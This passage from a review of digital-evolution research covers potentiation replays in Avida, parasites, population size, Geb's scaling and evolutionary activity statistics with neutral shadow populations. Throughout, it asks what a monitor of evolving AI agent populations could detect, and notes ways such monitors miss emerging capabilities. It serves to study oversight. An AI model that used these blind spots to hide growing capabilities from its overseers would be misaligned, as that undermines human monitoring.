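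All twelve *E. coli* populations had the same ancestor and the same citrate, but Leon, D'Alton and colleagues report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that only one could use the citrate after 30 years.

### Replaying digital evolution

Replay experiments with programs can be far more detailed, because researchers can restart from every ancestor in a lineage. The measurement itself is simple:

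potentiation of a saved state = replays in which the ability evolves ÷ all replays from that state

Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, applied it to a simple kind of learning in Avida. Each organism follows a path and receives a number at every point. The numbers for "left" and "right" are random and change with each birth, so an organism must learn which is which during its life. An organism can also follow the path without learning if it always assumes the same turn and corrects itself when it is wrong. Of 200 runs with identical starts, 16 led to learning and 140 to this error correction.

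The researchers chose four lineages that had evolved learning and ran 50 replays from every 50th step. Then they ran 50 from each individual step in the stretch where the chance of learning had risen most. In all four lineages, a single step had raised it by between 36 and 64 percentage points:

- In lineage A, the step made an instruction in the main loop redundant and had no effect on fitness. A later mutation could then replace that instruction with a useful one. Learning appeared 53 steps later.
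- In lineage B, the step let organisms turn left earlier and avoid an endless loop, which was immediately useful. The chance of learning rose from 44 to 80 percent, and learning appeared 91 steps later.
- In lineage C, the step was harmful and eliminated the partial learning that the parent was capable of. It also added 64 points, the largest gain of the four. Learning appeared 26 steps later.
- In lineage D, the step inserted a comparison that made no discernible difference to fitness. Eight steps later, another mutation combined with it to produce learning.

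Potentiation can also decline. An earlier mutation in lineage A had raised the chance that learning would evolve above 50 percent, but by step 480 the chance had fallen back to 20 percent. The organisms had code that stored the number for a left turn, but they weren't using it yet, so selection did not preserve it and mutations broke it. A partly evolved ability can therefore disappear before anyone detects it.

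Four lineages is a small sample, and the researchers had picked mostly the shortest ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution* (Ferguson, 2024) repeated the work with a harder version of the task. Only 50 of 4,000 runs evolved learning, and Ferguson replayed all 50. Across the 50, the largest single-step gain averaged 42 points and ranged from 20 to 88. The low end of that range is doubtful because each step had only 50 replays. When the true chance is near one half, the difference between two neighboring steps has a standard error of about 10 points, so noise alone would make the largest of 50 such differences around 20 points, which is still well below the average of 42.

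It isn't clear how far such sudden jumps carry over to other systems. In the citrate replays, the largest increase Ferguson could find was from none of 30 attempts to four of 30, over 500 generations. He suggests that genome size may explain part of the difference. An Avida organism with 100 instructions has roughly 9,000 possible single mutations, while *E. coli* has over 13 million even counting only substitutions, so any particular mutation is much less likely to occur in *E. coli*.

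### Why the same start leads to different results

Chance decides which mutations occur, and each one changes what later mutations can do. Two populations can therefore differ in how likely they are to evolve a capability long before they differ in behavior. Ferguson also replayed ten lineages that never evolved learning. In seven of them, the chance of evolving it never exceeded 6 percent, but in one it reached 46 percent before that potential was lost. At its peak, this lineage was more likely to evolve learning than many ancestors of lineages that did.

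An adequate solution can also keep a population from evolving a better one. Learners in Ferguson's experiment had higher fitness than organisms with any other strategy, yet more than half of the populations ended up with error correction. Learning was rare because it was hard to evolve, and a population that already corrects its errors well may have to get worse before it can learn. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), who were the first to evolve learning on such paths, found that it depended on simple reflexes evolving beforehand.

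One run of an agent population is therefore weak evidence about what the same setup will do next time. If the EQU ancestor had been an agent system that its developers tested once, they would have had a 54 percent chance of seeing no EQU.

### What a monitor could have caught

A monitor that tested every new organism for EQU would have found the ability at step 111, in the first organism that had it. It would have had no advance warning, because the previous change in that lineage cut fitness by more than half. A monitor that tested only the eight simpler functions would usually have recorded a decline, because the pivotal mutation destroyed at least one of them in 20 of the 23 populations. Without the reward for EQU, 20 of the 23 pivotal mutations would also have lowered fitness, so most of these organisms would probably have died out.

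Scores are no better at revealing potentiation. In 28 of Ferguson's 50 lineages, the step with the largest gain in potentiation had no significant effect on fitness, and in 15 of those the organism behaved exactly as its parent did on all 100 test paths. In another 21 lineages that step raised fitness, but so do many mutations that never lead to the capability. Ferguson found no sign that would have identified these steps as they happened.

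A monitor that tracked lineage and structure would have had more evidence. In the EQU populations, it could have recorded simpler functions accumulating and, with knockout tests, a growing number of instructions that each served several functions. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, although populations that never evolved EQU may have looked much the same. The monitor could also have generated and tested every genome one or two mutations away from the current one, as Ferguson and Ofria did in retrospect. At the decisive step in lineage D, the number of two-mutation variants that could learn jumped from under 800 to over 100,000, which would have been a clear warning. But in lineage B there were none, even after the chance of learning had reached 80 percent, and in lineage C the number fell at the step that added 64 points.

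Replays measure potential more directly, but someone has to specify the ability first. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) also warn in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* that measuring potential this way takes longer than letting the original run finish. They evolved programs to classify a number as small, large or neither, and only three of 1,000 populations solved the problem. Replaying those three populations 100 times from every generation took more than 36,000 further runs.

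In one of the three, the chance of success jumped from 1 to 40 percent in a single generation, 36 generations before the solution appeared. The best program's score stayed at 75 percent throughout the jump, and the dominant lineage didn't change in that generation. The cause must have been outside that lineage, perhaps in the mix of other programs present, so a monitor that saved only the eventual winner's ancestors would not have recorded it.

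## What makes complexity grow, stall or shrink

Ferguson's replays started the same experiment from different ancestors. Other researchers have kept the ancestor the same and changed the available tasks, the other organisms, the population size or the rules for reproducing. Complexity kept rising under some of these conditions and stalled or fell under others.

### With and without tasks

The clearest comparison comes from Avida experiments in *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019). Some runs rewarded no tasks and others rewarded the nine logic functions. Populations were 500, 1,000 or 2,000, with 30 runs for each combination of reward condition and population size. The paper counts the instructions each organism couldn't lose without losing fitness, and its measure of complexity is the highest count among organisms whose descendants survived.

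Without tasks, complexity rose quickly, then fell and leveled off, probably because selection for fast copying favors simpler code. With the nine tasks, complexity was still rising at the end of the runs. Selection favored efficiency there too, but a program had to be complex to benefit fully from the tasks. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2000) had already reported growing complexity in Avida populations of 3,600, using a different measure based on how much each position in the genome varies across the population.

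The organisms without tasks became more efficient copiers as their complexity fell, so a monitor that used complexity as a stand-in for capability would have wrongly reported a loss of ability. Dolson and colleagues also found that Avida produced fewer new genomes over time, presumably because helpful mutations became harder to find, so complexity can rise while novelty falls.

AI agents usually have tasks, so they are closer to the condition where complexity kept rising. But that condition had only nine tasks, so complexity would presumably have stopped rising at some point.

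### Parasites in Tierra and Stringmol

Other organisms can also make extra code worth having. Tierra rewarded only copying, yet Ray reported a series of new ways to exploit neighbors and resist exploitation. Hosts evolved immunity to the 45-instruction parasites, and then hyperparasites appeared, which captured a parasite's processor when it tried to run their code. Later programs could copy themselves only in groups, and cheaters evolved that exploited those groups. However, *Creativity in Evolution* describes the innovations in Tierra and similar systems as fairly restricted.

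Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, followed this kind of contest instruction by instruction. In their system, Stringmol, a program doesn't copy itself. It binds to another program and copies that one:

R + C → R + C + C

R is the replicator and C is the program it copies, which is often another replicator. A parasite is a program that replicators copy but that can't copy them. It needs no copying code, so it can be very short, and short programs take less time to copy.

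In earlier experiments, where any program could meet any other, parasites drove the system extinct. Hickinbotham and colleagues put the programs on a grid and let them bind only to their neighbors, which let some patches of replicators escape the parasites. Even so, 12 of 20 runs died out within two million time steps.

In the eight surviving runs, the replicators evolved defenses that slowed them down. One run, which the researchers traced in detail, began with a hand-written replicator of 65 instructions that took 230 steps to copy another of its kind. The replicator's descendants became shorter, but they also began to overwrite their own code with an identical copy before copying their partner. The overwriting added the same delay however short the partner was, so parasites gained less from being short. It also roughly doubled the mutation rate, because it used the same error-prone instruction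 as ordinary copying.

Later replicators handed control to their partner partway through the reaction, and made a copy only if the partner's code handed it back. Copying one of their own kind now took 262 steps. A parasite without the code to hand control back didn't get copied, and the reaction kept it from binding to another replicator for 218 steps.

New parasites soon got past this check. Most were mutated replicators that could no longer copy but had inherited the code needed to pass the check. The replicators then evolved two more checks, and by time step 1.5 million only 323 of 5,671 reactions, or 6 percent, were parasitic. With so few parasites, the defenses became more of a burden than a benefit. The replicators became simpler and shorter again, and parasites returned.

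So a population can lose an ability because the ability worked, and someone who tested these replicators only at the end of the run would have underestimated what their ancestors could do.

Parasites don't always have this effect. *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (Seoane and Solé, 2019) models hosts that earn rewards by predicting a string of random bits, and parasites that live by predicting the hosts. Parasites could push hosts toward more complex and resource-intensive predictions, but they could also make the whole ecosystem collapse. In one experiment, hosts could confuse parasites by acting partly at random, but this made the hosts' own predictions worse. Acting randomly was worthwhile only when parasites took a moderate share of the reward. Parasites that took less died out anyway, and those that took more survived however randomly the hosts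 behaved.

### Parasites in Avida

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of parasites with a full set of controls, using a version of Avida that allows them. A parasite could infect a host if the two shared at least one of the nine logic functions, and it then took 80 percent of the host's processor time.

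Fifty populations of hosts evolved with parasites and fifty without, for about 7,900 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. Each population began with a single host that could perform only one function, NOT. A host needed to perform only one function to obtain the resources for reproduction, and hard functions brought no more resources than easy ones.

EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. Parasites apparently had some of the same effect as the graded rewards in the experiments by Lenski and colleagues.

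Zaman and colleagues argue that hosts evolved harder functions because parasites kept the ability to infect hosts that used older ones. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, including some that few hosts still used. Hosts therefore couldn't escape by going back to an old function and had to find a new one, which was usually harder. In the researchers' view, an arms race alone doesn't explain this growth. EQU gives hosts no special protection, since any parasite that can perform it can infect a host that uses it, and the two sides could have alternated between two easy functions indefinitely.

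The controls support this explanation:

- When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up much less complex than those that kept their parasites, but still more complex than hosts that had never had any.
- When they held the mix of parasites fixed, hosts reached an intermediate level of complexity. The same happened when they replayed a changing mix recorded in an earlier run, which couldn't respond to the new hosts.
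- When they matched one host against one parasite at a time, so that no diverse parasite population could build up, hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites (p = 0.43).

Mutations that replaced one function with another in a single step were also more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. Selection didn't favor this directly, but lineages that could switch functions quickly were more likely to survive.

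Still, complexity didn't rise indefinitely. In runs that started with hosts performing only EQU, complexity fell at first because the hosts could escape by switching to easier functions. It then settled at about the same level as in the runs that started with NOT. Parasites raised the level at which complexity settled, but no function harder than EQU was available.

Most hosts performed just one function throughout, so a monitor would have had to record which functions each organism performed, not just how many, to detect the growth. Competing AI agents might face similar pressure if old exploits stay available, for example in a shared skill library, because returning to an earlier strategy would then be unsafe.

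### Population size and mutation rate

In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) found that how much a population evolves does not simply increase with its size, even though larger populations produce more mutations. They evolved Avida populations of between 10 and 10,000 organisms for 250,000 generations, with 100 populations of each size, starting from an ancestor with only 15 instructions.

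Genomes grew longest in the smallest and largest populations, with medians of 35 and 36 instructions, and were shortest in populations of about 50. In the smallest populations, chance often outweighs selection, so slightly harmful insertions spread to every member, and later mutations could make some of the extra code useful. In the largest populations, genomes grew mainly through rare insertions that were immediately beneficial.

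The number of logic functions followed a similar pattern, but the smallest and largest populations were less alike. Surviving populations of ten evolved a median of four functions, those of 1,000 and 10,000 a median of one, and all other sizes a median of zero. The median of four excludes the 47 of 100 populations of ten that died out. Their genomes had grown and accumulated so many harmful mutations that none of their offspring were viable. Counting these populations as having no functions would lower the median to roughly the number evolved by the worst-performing survivors.

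Mutation rate explains part of the small populations' advantage. At a fixed error rate per instruction, a longer genome gets more mutations per birth. When LaBar and Adami held the rate per genome at the ancestor's level, none of the populations of ten individuals died out, but their median number of functions fell from four to two, which was still higher than at any other population size. When they made deletions nine times as common as insertions, the advantage disappeared, and only the largest populations had a median above zero.

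Other studies found no advantage for small populations. In *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms*, the fitness of digital organisms usually grew faster and leveled off higher in larger populations, but increasing the population beyond about 1,000 brought little further benefit. Dolson and colleagues evolved strings of 20 bits in which each bit's effect on fitness depended on its neighbors. Cutting the population from 200 to 20 slightly lowered complexity.

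These results may not conflict with LaBar and Adami's. The study of life-like organisms measured fitness, and its organisms could be similarly fit while differing greatly in complexity. The bit strings had a fixed length, so small populations couldn't gain from spare code as they did in Avida. Population size probably predicts complexity poorly unless one also knows whether genomes can grow and how often they lose material.

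Dolson and colleagues also doubled the mutation rate of their bit strings, from 5 to 10 percent per bit. Only those populations were still reliably producing new, lasting genomes at the end, but their complexity was much lower because mutations kept breaking well-adapted organisms.

How often AI agents delete artifacts may matter as much as how many agents there are. A population that keeps every note and skill has more old material to build on, as the small Avida populations did before deletions became common. It may also accumulate more errors.

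### The rules for reproducing

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, tried to work out what a world must contain for evolution to keep producing novelty. They proposed four conditions:

- Individuals must meet some nontrivial requirement before they can reproduce.
- New kinds of individuals create new ways to meet that requirement.
- Individuals decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world.
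- There is no built-in limit on how large or complex individuals can become.

Soros and Stanley built a world called Chromaria to test these ideas. Its creatures are colored shapes, each steered by an evolved neural network. A creature gets one attempt to plant itself, which succeeds only if the surrounding colors are close enough to its own. If it succeeds, it stays there permanently and eventually gets to reproduce. At the start, a colored border provides the only suitable ground, but every planted creature adds colors that later ones can match. Soros and Stanley compare this to giraffes, which couldn't have evolved before there were trees.

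The first experiment compared ten normal runs with ten in which planted creatures were invisible to one another, so that no creature could create an opportunity for another. Each run lasted 50,000 reproductions. Every normal run spread beyond its starting state, while none of the altered runs did. The variance in the creatures' positions as they moved around was also 2.5 to 3.4 times as large in the normal runs.

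Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied how closely colors had to match for a creature to reproduce, in 50 runs of 350,000 reproductions. Evolution stagnated when the requirement was very strict and when every creature could reproduce regardless of the match. It diversified in an orderly way between those extremes. A requirement could hold evolution back even when many creatures met it, so the share of creatures that reproduce is a poor guide to how restrictive the requirement is.

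Soros (2018) extended the tests in *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*. Dolson and colleagues summarize the results as strong evidence that three of the four conditions are necessary for change and novelty in Chromaria: the requirement for reproduction, new ways of meeting it, and individuals' control over their own interactions. The tests did not cover the fourth condition, room to grow.

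I would be cautious about applying these results to other systems, as with any test run in a single world built around the conditions being tested.

When planted creatures were invisible, for example, new creatures could match only the border and the background, so it isn't very surprising that novelty stopped. Soros and Stanley also leave open whether their four conditions are enough. But populations of AI agents that share tools probably meet several of them without anyone intending it. Agents choose many of their own actions, and a tool that one agent writes can give others a new way to complete a task.

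### Geb and the effect of scale

Room to grow has been tested most carefully in Geb, a grid world where agents move, fight and reproduce. Each agent's genes direct the growth of the neural network that controls it, and the designers set no goal or fitness score. Observers have seen agents follow, flee from and mimic one another. Geb is the only artificial system to have passed a strict statistical test for unbounded evolution.

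Channon (2019), in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, tested whether Geb's agents would keep getting more complex in a larger world. He measured an agent's complexity as the number of different genes involved in building its neural network. He varied the side of the square world from 10 to 80 cells, which capped the population at 100 to 6,400 agents, and the maximum number of neurons per agent from 20 to 160. He ran each combination 20 times.

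Raising either limit alone helped only up to a point. A larger population didn't help much if the agents' brains were too small, and larger brains didn't help much if the population was too small. When Channon raised both together, maximum complexity kept growing, but only logarithmically. With the neuron limit set at twice the side of the world, the fitted relationship is

maximum complexity ≈ 10.17 + 1.87 × log₂(neuron limit ÷ 20)

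At the largest size he ran, this gives 10.17 + 1.87 × 3, or about 16 genes. Each doubling of both limits quadruples the maximum population but adds fewer than two genes.

In *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024), Channon extends the formula to a world a million times as long on each side, with a million times as many neurons per agent. The population could then reach 6.4 quadrillion, and the most complex agent would have about 53 active genes. Humans, mice and the roundworm *C. elegans* each have around 20,000 protein-coding genes. Reaching that number in Geb would take more than 10,000 further doublings.

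Channon presents this as a thought experiment, and it extrapolates a line fitted over an eightfold range by another factor of a million. He also notes that it doesn't necessarily conflict with the history of life, since Earth has far more than 6.4 quadrillion bacteria and similar organisms. Geb's agents are also hard to interpret beyond the early stages, so nobody knows how much more an agent with 16 active genes can do than one with 10.

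### Slow growth or missing ingredients

Tierra reached stasis, Avida without tasks ended up with simpler self-copying programs, and Geb needs enormous increases in scale for small gains. These results may mean that complexity rarely grows in an unattended population, and grows slowly when it does. Alternatively, the systems may have lacked something that growth depends on. Soros and Stanley take this view, arguing that lack of time is probably not the only reason artificial worlds fall so far short of nature.

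When a population fails to make modest gains in complexity, the controlled experiments suggest that it is more likely to be missing an ingredient than to be growing slowly. Zaman and colleagues kept the ancestor and the length of the run the same, and adding parasites raised the number of populations with EQU from none to 17 of 50. Slow growth alone can't explain that difference. Tasks had a similarly clear effect on complexity in Avida, and visible neighbors had a similarly clear effect on novelty in Chromaria.

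The evidence for growth without limit is less encouraging. Parasites only raised the level at which complexity settled. Geb's agents interact freely without a fixed goal, but their complexity grows only logarithmically. Channon suggests that faster growth may require populations to become better at evolving, or to undergo major transitions like the one from single cells to multicellular life. No experiment described here has shown that either would be enough.

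Someone monitoring AI agents should worry about modest gains too, and agents often have the conditions that produced those gains: varied tasks, other agents to respond to and room to store new material. Geb's formula is also a poor way to forecast agents' growth, because it describes genes accumulating through random mutation. Removing one condition at a time, as Zaman and colleagues did with parasites, would better show what drives growth in a particular agent population.

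## Telling adaptation from chance with a neutral shadow population

Channon measured complexity in Geb by counting the genes that agents use. But a gene can stay in use for a long time without helping agents survive, because chance also affects which genes are passed on. To tell which genes are useful, researchers need to know how long each would have lasted by chance alone. They usually estimate this with a neutral shadow, a parallel population whose survivors are picked at random.

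### Why persistence is weak evidence

Echo is a simulated world, designed by John Holland, in which agents gather resources, fight, trade and mate. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, ran it with mutation rates from 0 to 1. When the mutation rate was close to zero, only one genotype existed at a time, except briefly. That genotype aged one step with every step of the run, so any measure based on age rose indefinitely. Age rose just as fast in Echo's neutral shadow, where no genotype could have an advantage, so the rise wasn't evidence of adaptation.

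Growing variety can mislead in the same way. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), Maley built a deliberately trivial model in which species spread across an empty 256 by 256 grid and one bit of the genotype flips at every reproduction. Genotype has no effect on survival or reproduction, yet the number of different genotypes kept climbing until Maley stopped the run with half the grid full. AI agents that kept making pointless edits to shared notes could produce a similar rise in variety.

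### Counting how long components last

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard introduced evolutionary activity statistics in the early 1990s. They attach a counter to every component, such as a gene or a whole genome, and the counter goes up for as long as the component is present. The counters have no effect on the population. In his 2024 testing procedure, Channon sets out the simplest version, which starts with presence:

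Δᵢ(t) = 1 if component i exists at time t, and 0 otherwise

A component's activity is the sum of these values so far:

aᵢ(t) = Δᵢ(0) + Δᵢ(1) + … + Δᵢ(t) if component i exists at t, and 0 otherwise

Total activity is the sum of aᵢ(t) over all components. A component's activity counts as zero while the component is absent, but if the component returns, its count resumes from where it left off.

Presence is a crude measure, since one copy of a gene counts as much as a thousand. But it requires only a record of when each component existed, so researchers can apply it to fossils as well as programs. They rarely have the computing power to update that record at every step, so they take snapshots at regular intervals.

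The first step of Channon's procedure requires measuring only total activity. If it levels off, the system can't pass the full test, so the researchers can stop before building a shadow population. By 2024, total activity had been shown to keep growing in only two self-contained artificial systems, Geb and a computational ecosystem built by Pichler. A self-contained system has no continuing input from outside, which excludes internet traffic and the global economy because people constantly add to them.

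### How the shadow works

The creatures in Echo's shadow have no location and can't eat or fight. Whenever a creature is born in the real run, a random shadow creature reproduces, and whenever one dies in the real run, a random shadow creature dies. The child inherits its parent's genotype unless it mutates, which happens at the same rate as in the real run. A shadow genotype can still become common or last a long time, but only by chance.

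Bedau and colleagues ran the shadow alongside Echo from start to finish and subtracted its activity from the real run's. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006) applied this method to Geb and reported a weakness: the two populations grow less alike the longer they run. After millions of steps, for example, the genes in the real population are probably much more alike than those in the shadow. The researcher wants to know how random selection would affect the real population, but the shadow by then shows its effect on a different one. In Geb, median activity kept rising in both the real run and the shadow, and Channon could draw no firm conclusion from the difference.

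He solved this by resetting the shadow after every snapshot, copying both the population and the activity history from the real run. Each interval between snapshots then starts from the current population and shows which components random selection would have lost.

Resetting makes averages misleading, however. The components that the shadow loses between resets are mostly ones with low activity, so the average activity of those that remain goes up, even though none of them has gained anything. Channon therefore makes the subtraction separately for each component:

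corrected increment = Δᵢ(t) in the real run − Δᵢ(t) in the shadow

corrected activity = sum of the corrected increments up to t if component i exists in the real run at t, and 0 otherwise

A component gains a point when it survives in the real run but not in the shadow, and loses a point when the opposite happens. If it survives in both, or in neither, its score stays the same.

The interval between snapshots has to be long enough for the shadow to lose components. If it is too short, nearly every component survives in both populations and scores close to zero. Channon used 1,000 time steps, during which Geb's shadow often lost even components with very high activity. Some useful genes still score too low because in Geb they tend to have many redundant copies in each genome, so they can survive long periods of random selection in the shadow.

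The remaining problem is how high a score must be before luck is an unlikely explanation. A component that makes no difference to survival is as likely to lose points as to gain them, so the scores of such components should be spread evenly around zero. Channon therefore uses the most negative score in the run to estimate how far luck alone can move a score, and sets the threshold at its absolute value. A component that scores above the threshold counts as adaptive. If the lowest score belongs to a harmful component instead of a neutral one, the threshold is stricter than it needs to be.

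The last statistic, new activity, measures how much adaptive novelty is arriving:

new activity = sum of the corrected activities of newly adaptive components ÷ number of components in the real run

### An example over ten snapshots

Suppose a population has four components, A, B, C and D, all present in the real run at the tenth snapshot. These invented figures show how many of the ten snapshots each appeared in:

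| Component | Real run | Shadow | Corrected activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 6 |

If −3 is the lowest score in the run, the threshold is 3, and A and D count as adaptive. B was present more than half the time, but it would have lasted almost as long under random selection. Correction reduces total activity from 28 to 7 + 1 − 3 + 6 = 11. The median corrected score is 3.5, halfway between 1 and 6.

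C appeared seven times in the shadow but only four times in the real run, even though the shadow begins each interval as a copy of the real population. C can lose a point when the real population loses it during an interval in which the shadow keeps it. But the shadow could have inherited C at most four times, so mutation must also have re-created it there at least three times.

Suppose the researchers calculate new activity at the fifth and tenth snapshots, and that A had passed the threshold by the fifth but D hadn't. D is then the only newly adaptive component at the tenth, so new activity is 6/4 = 1.5. A component counts as new only once, so D would add nothing to new activity at later checks. If the researchers had checked every snapshot, they would have counted D as soon as it passed 3, with a score of 4 instead of 6.

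### Classes of evolutionary dynamics

Bedau and colleagues sorted evolving systems into classes by their diversity (the number of different components), new activity and mean activity per component. Channon later divided the third class into three, and replaced the mean with the median because a single component that never disappears makes the mean rise forever when diversity is limited.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Activity per component | Example |
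| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | Echo with mutation near 0 or 1 |
| 2: bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3a: unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | The fossil record |
| 3b: unbounded | bounded | positive | unbounded | Geb |
| 3c: unbounded | unbounded | positive | unbounded | No artificial example |

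"Unbounded" and "positive" have exact definitions here. A statistic f is unbounded if

lim (highest value of f so far ÷ t) > 0 as t → ∞

and positive if its average over the whole run stays above zero in the same limit. The first definition is demanding, because the highest value has to keep growing at least in proportion to time. A statistic that grew forever but more and more slowly, like the logarithm of time, would count as bounded.

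No run is long enough to establish a limit, and diversity can't grow forever on a computer with finite memory, so Channon recommends that researchers state how far they have followed a trend. The last two steps of his procedure are the tests of larger worlds that revealed Geb's slow, logarithmic growth.

The fossil record was put in class 3a without a shadow, because nobody can rerun the history of life with random survivors. Bedau and colleagues used two fossil collections, one covering 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. They argued that a badly adapted family would probably have died out before leaving fossils. This argument is plausible for families that lasted millions of years, but it wouldn't work for AI agents whose software logs every file they write, including useless ones. The collections may also exaggerate the growth in diversity, because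 recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones.

### Geb's classification

To apply the statistics to Geb, Channon had to decide what to count as a component. Whole genomes were unsuitable because they change length and contain much that has no effect. He tried the individual rules that direct the growth of an agent's neural network, but parts of a rule can mutate without changing anything, and each such mutation replaced an established component with a new one whose count started from zero. He settled on the parts of a rule where mutations usually have an effect, and counted only rules that agents used.

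He then ran Geb 20 times with the resetting shadow. In a typical run, corrected total and median activity kept growing for more than 8 million time steps, and new activity stayed positive. Diversity was bounded, as Channon had expected, because a world of at most 400 agents has room for only a species or two. This puts Geb in class 3b. The five exceptions were three runs that effectively went extinct and two that stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes these failures to the small population and expects larger ones to avoid the problem. As of 2024, no other self-contained artificial system had passed this corrected test.

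Channon argues that Geb could not have passed the test simply because its genomes can grow without limit. If selection in Geb were random, its shadow would follow the same rules as the real run, so corrected activity would wander around zero however long the genomes became.

The statistics don't show what the successful genes do. In every run of Geb that Channon watched, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to fight and mate. Later, agents evolved that could turn to face the circling ones and attack them. Channon could say little about the species that followed, except that they were different. Someone monitoring AI agents might similarly learn that a new file is useful to the agents but still have to test what it lets them do.

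The test is also slow. Channon used a threshold of 30 for all 20 runs, and a gene can gain at most one point per snapshot, so no gene could count as adaptive until about 30,000 time steps after it appeared. In an earlier run of 6 million steps, Geb's agents reproduced more than 580 million times. At that rate, nearly 3 million births occur before the test can detect even a gene that is useful from the start.

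### Attempts to fool the test

A test that only one artificial system has passed may be a good test, or it may just happen to suit that system. In *Validation of evolutionary activity metrics for long-term evolutionary dynamics*, Stout and Spector (2005) looked for evidence against the test by trying to get an unbounded classification from systems that nobody would consider lifelike. They tried populations that changed only by random drift, populations evolving toward a fixed goal, and populations whose goal changed at regular intervals, first with simple goals and then with more complex ones. None passed.

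Stout and Spector noticed a trade-off in populations with simple goals, which could either keep producing new components or keep their old ones. The test requires both. To pass, a system would need goals that keep changing in ways that make new adaptations necessary without making the old ones useless, and they doubted that any simple goal could do this. They also considered Channon's correction of individual components especially important, because it prevents false results caused by the shadow drifting away from the real population.

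Dolson and colleagues are less impressed with the classification. They write that it's relatively easy to build a system that reaches the most open-ended class but doesn't match anyone's idea of open-ended evolution. Maley had claimed to do this with two toy models, years before Channon's correction. In one, simulated parasites evolve to match a fixed pattern of hosts, and Maley thought nobody would be satisfied with it as an example of open-ended evolution. Channon rejects both claims. The parasite model had less new activity than its shadow, the other model had lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley had examined both only during their early growth. The two models are therefore poor evidence that a system can easily pass the corrected test without open-ended evolution. Stout and Spector's failures are better evidence that the test is robust, although they tried only a few kinds of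 system.

### The Tree of Life Simulation

*A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (De Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) shows how much difference the correction can make. It applies the first three steps of Channon's procedure to the Tree of Life Simulation, which Sinapayen had created. Agents live on a 50 by 50 grid and eat one another. Random agents keep appearing in the middle of the grid, and most die without reproducing. Eventually a few reproduce, and within a few hundred time steps their descendants usually form an unbroken chain of generations. Half of all offspring are mutants, and each trait of a mutant has a 60 percent chance of changing.

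De Pinho and Sinapayen defined a gene as one value of one trait, such as a speed of 3, and did 20 runs of 2 million time steps each. Before correction, total activity looked unbounded in 8 runs, bounded in 4 and unclear in 8. After correction, total and median activity were bounded in all 20 runs, and even declined. New activity was zero most of the time.

Part of the apparent growth may have come from genes that kept returning. With so much mutation, a gene such as a speed of 3 can disappear and soon come back, and its count then resumes from where it stopped. A gene could therefore build up a large total over 2 million steps without being especially useful.

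Selection must still produce some adaptation in the simulation, because only a few of its first agents manage to reproduce, and their descendants fill the grid. The method may also have made new activity hard to detect. Corrected activity fell below zero, possibly because random selection preserves more variety, as the researchers suggest, and many genes therefore existed only in the shadow. Channon's threshold depends on the most negative score, so when many scores are far below zero, the threshold is high and a moderately useful gene may never reach it.

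The result also depends on which genes are counted. Agents use inherited sensors to decide which other agents to eat, but the researchers' list of genes leaves out the sensors. If predators kept evolving better ways to detect prey, this analysis would miss it unless the change also affected traits such as speed or lifespan. De Pinho and Sinapayen acknowledge that the simulation might pass if they counted individuals or species instead of genes. They also judged by eye whether each curve was still rising, and they recommend a more systematic method. Eight of the 20 uncorrected runs were unclear, so another observer might well have counted a different number as unbounded.

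### Useful changes the test can miss

Even an accurate shadow can't reveal adaptation when useful components don't last. In Maley's other disputed model, hosts and parasites evolve together. A successful new host spreads quickly, which favors parasites that can exploit it, so its success is brief. Selection clearly operated in this model, yet components lasted less time on average than in the shadow. Competing AI agents might replace their tactics just as quickly, and a monitor based on persistence could then misclassify rapid improvement as noise.

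Maley suggested looking for components that are young but already have many copies. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of evolving patterns in a simulated world, uses a measure with a similar purpose. It counts a component only when its share of the population is rising, not whenever it is present. Such a measure would respond sooner to a takeover, but useless components can also spread by chance, so researchers would still need a shadow population for comparison.

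The opposite problem arises when useful components never change. Selection may preserve an old gene because losing it would be harmful. The gene survives in the real run and often disappears from the shadow, so its score keeps rising although nothing new has evolved. Using the median protects against one or two such genes, but Dolson and colleagues point out that it fails if more than half of the components are preserved this way. The system could then qualify for class 3b even if the rest of the population were producing limited novelty. For AI agents, a rising total might mean only that they still depend on the tools they had at the start.

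Like most definitions of open-ended evolution, the statistics can also miss a new kind of component that nobody chose to track. Bedau and colleagues called this the emergence problem but weren't sure how serious it would be in practice, because a major change at one level often affects others. For example, counting cell types would have revealed a burst of activity when multicellular life began, even if nobody had thought to count organisms. But this works only if the new development changes which existing components survive. If agents began to combine old skill files in a new way, every file might persist exactly as before, and the statistics might miss the change.

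To build a shadow, researchers must also find every point where selection acts and make the choice there random. This is manageable in Geb because the software controls every birth and death. Dolson and colleagues consider it challenging in many other systems, and it would be even harder with AI agents, because their decisions about which notes to reuse are a form of selection. Dolson and colleagues instead propose a persistence filter, which counts only components whose descendants survive for a set number of generations. Channon objects that useless components can persist too.

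## Measuring novelty, complexity and diversity, and what the measures miss

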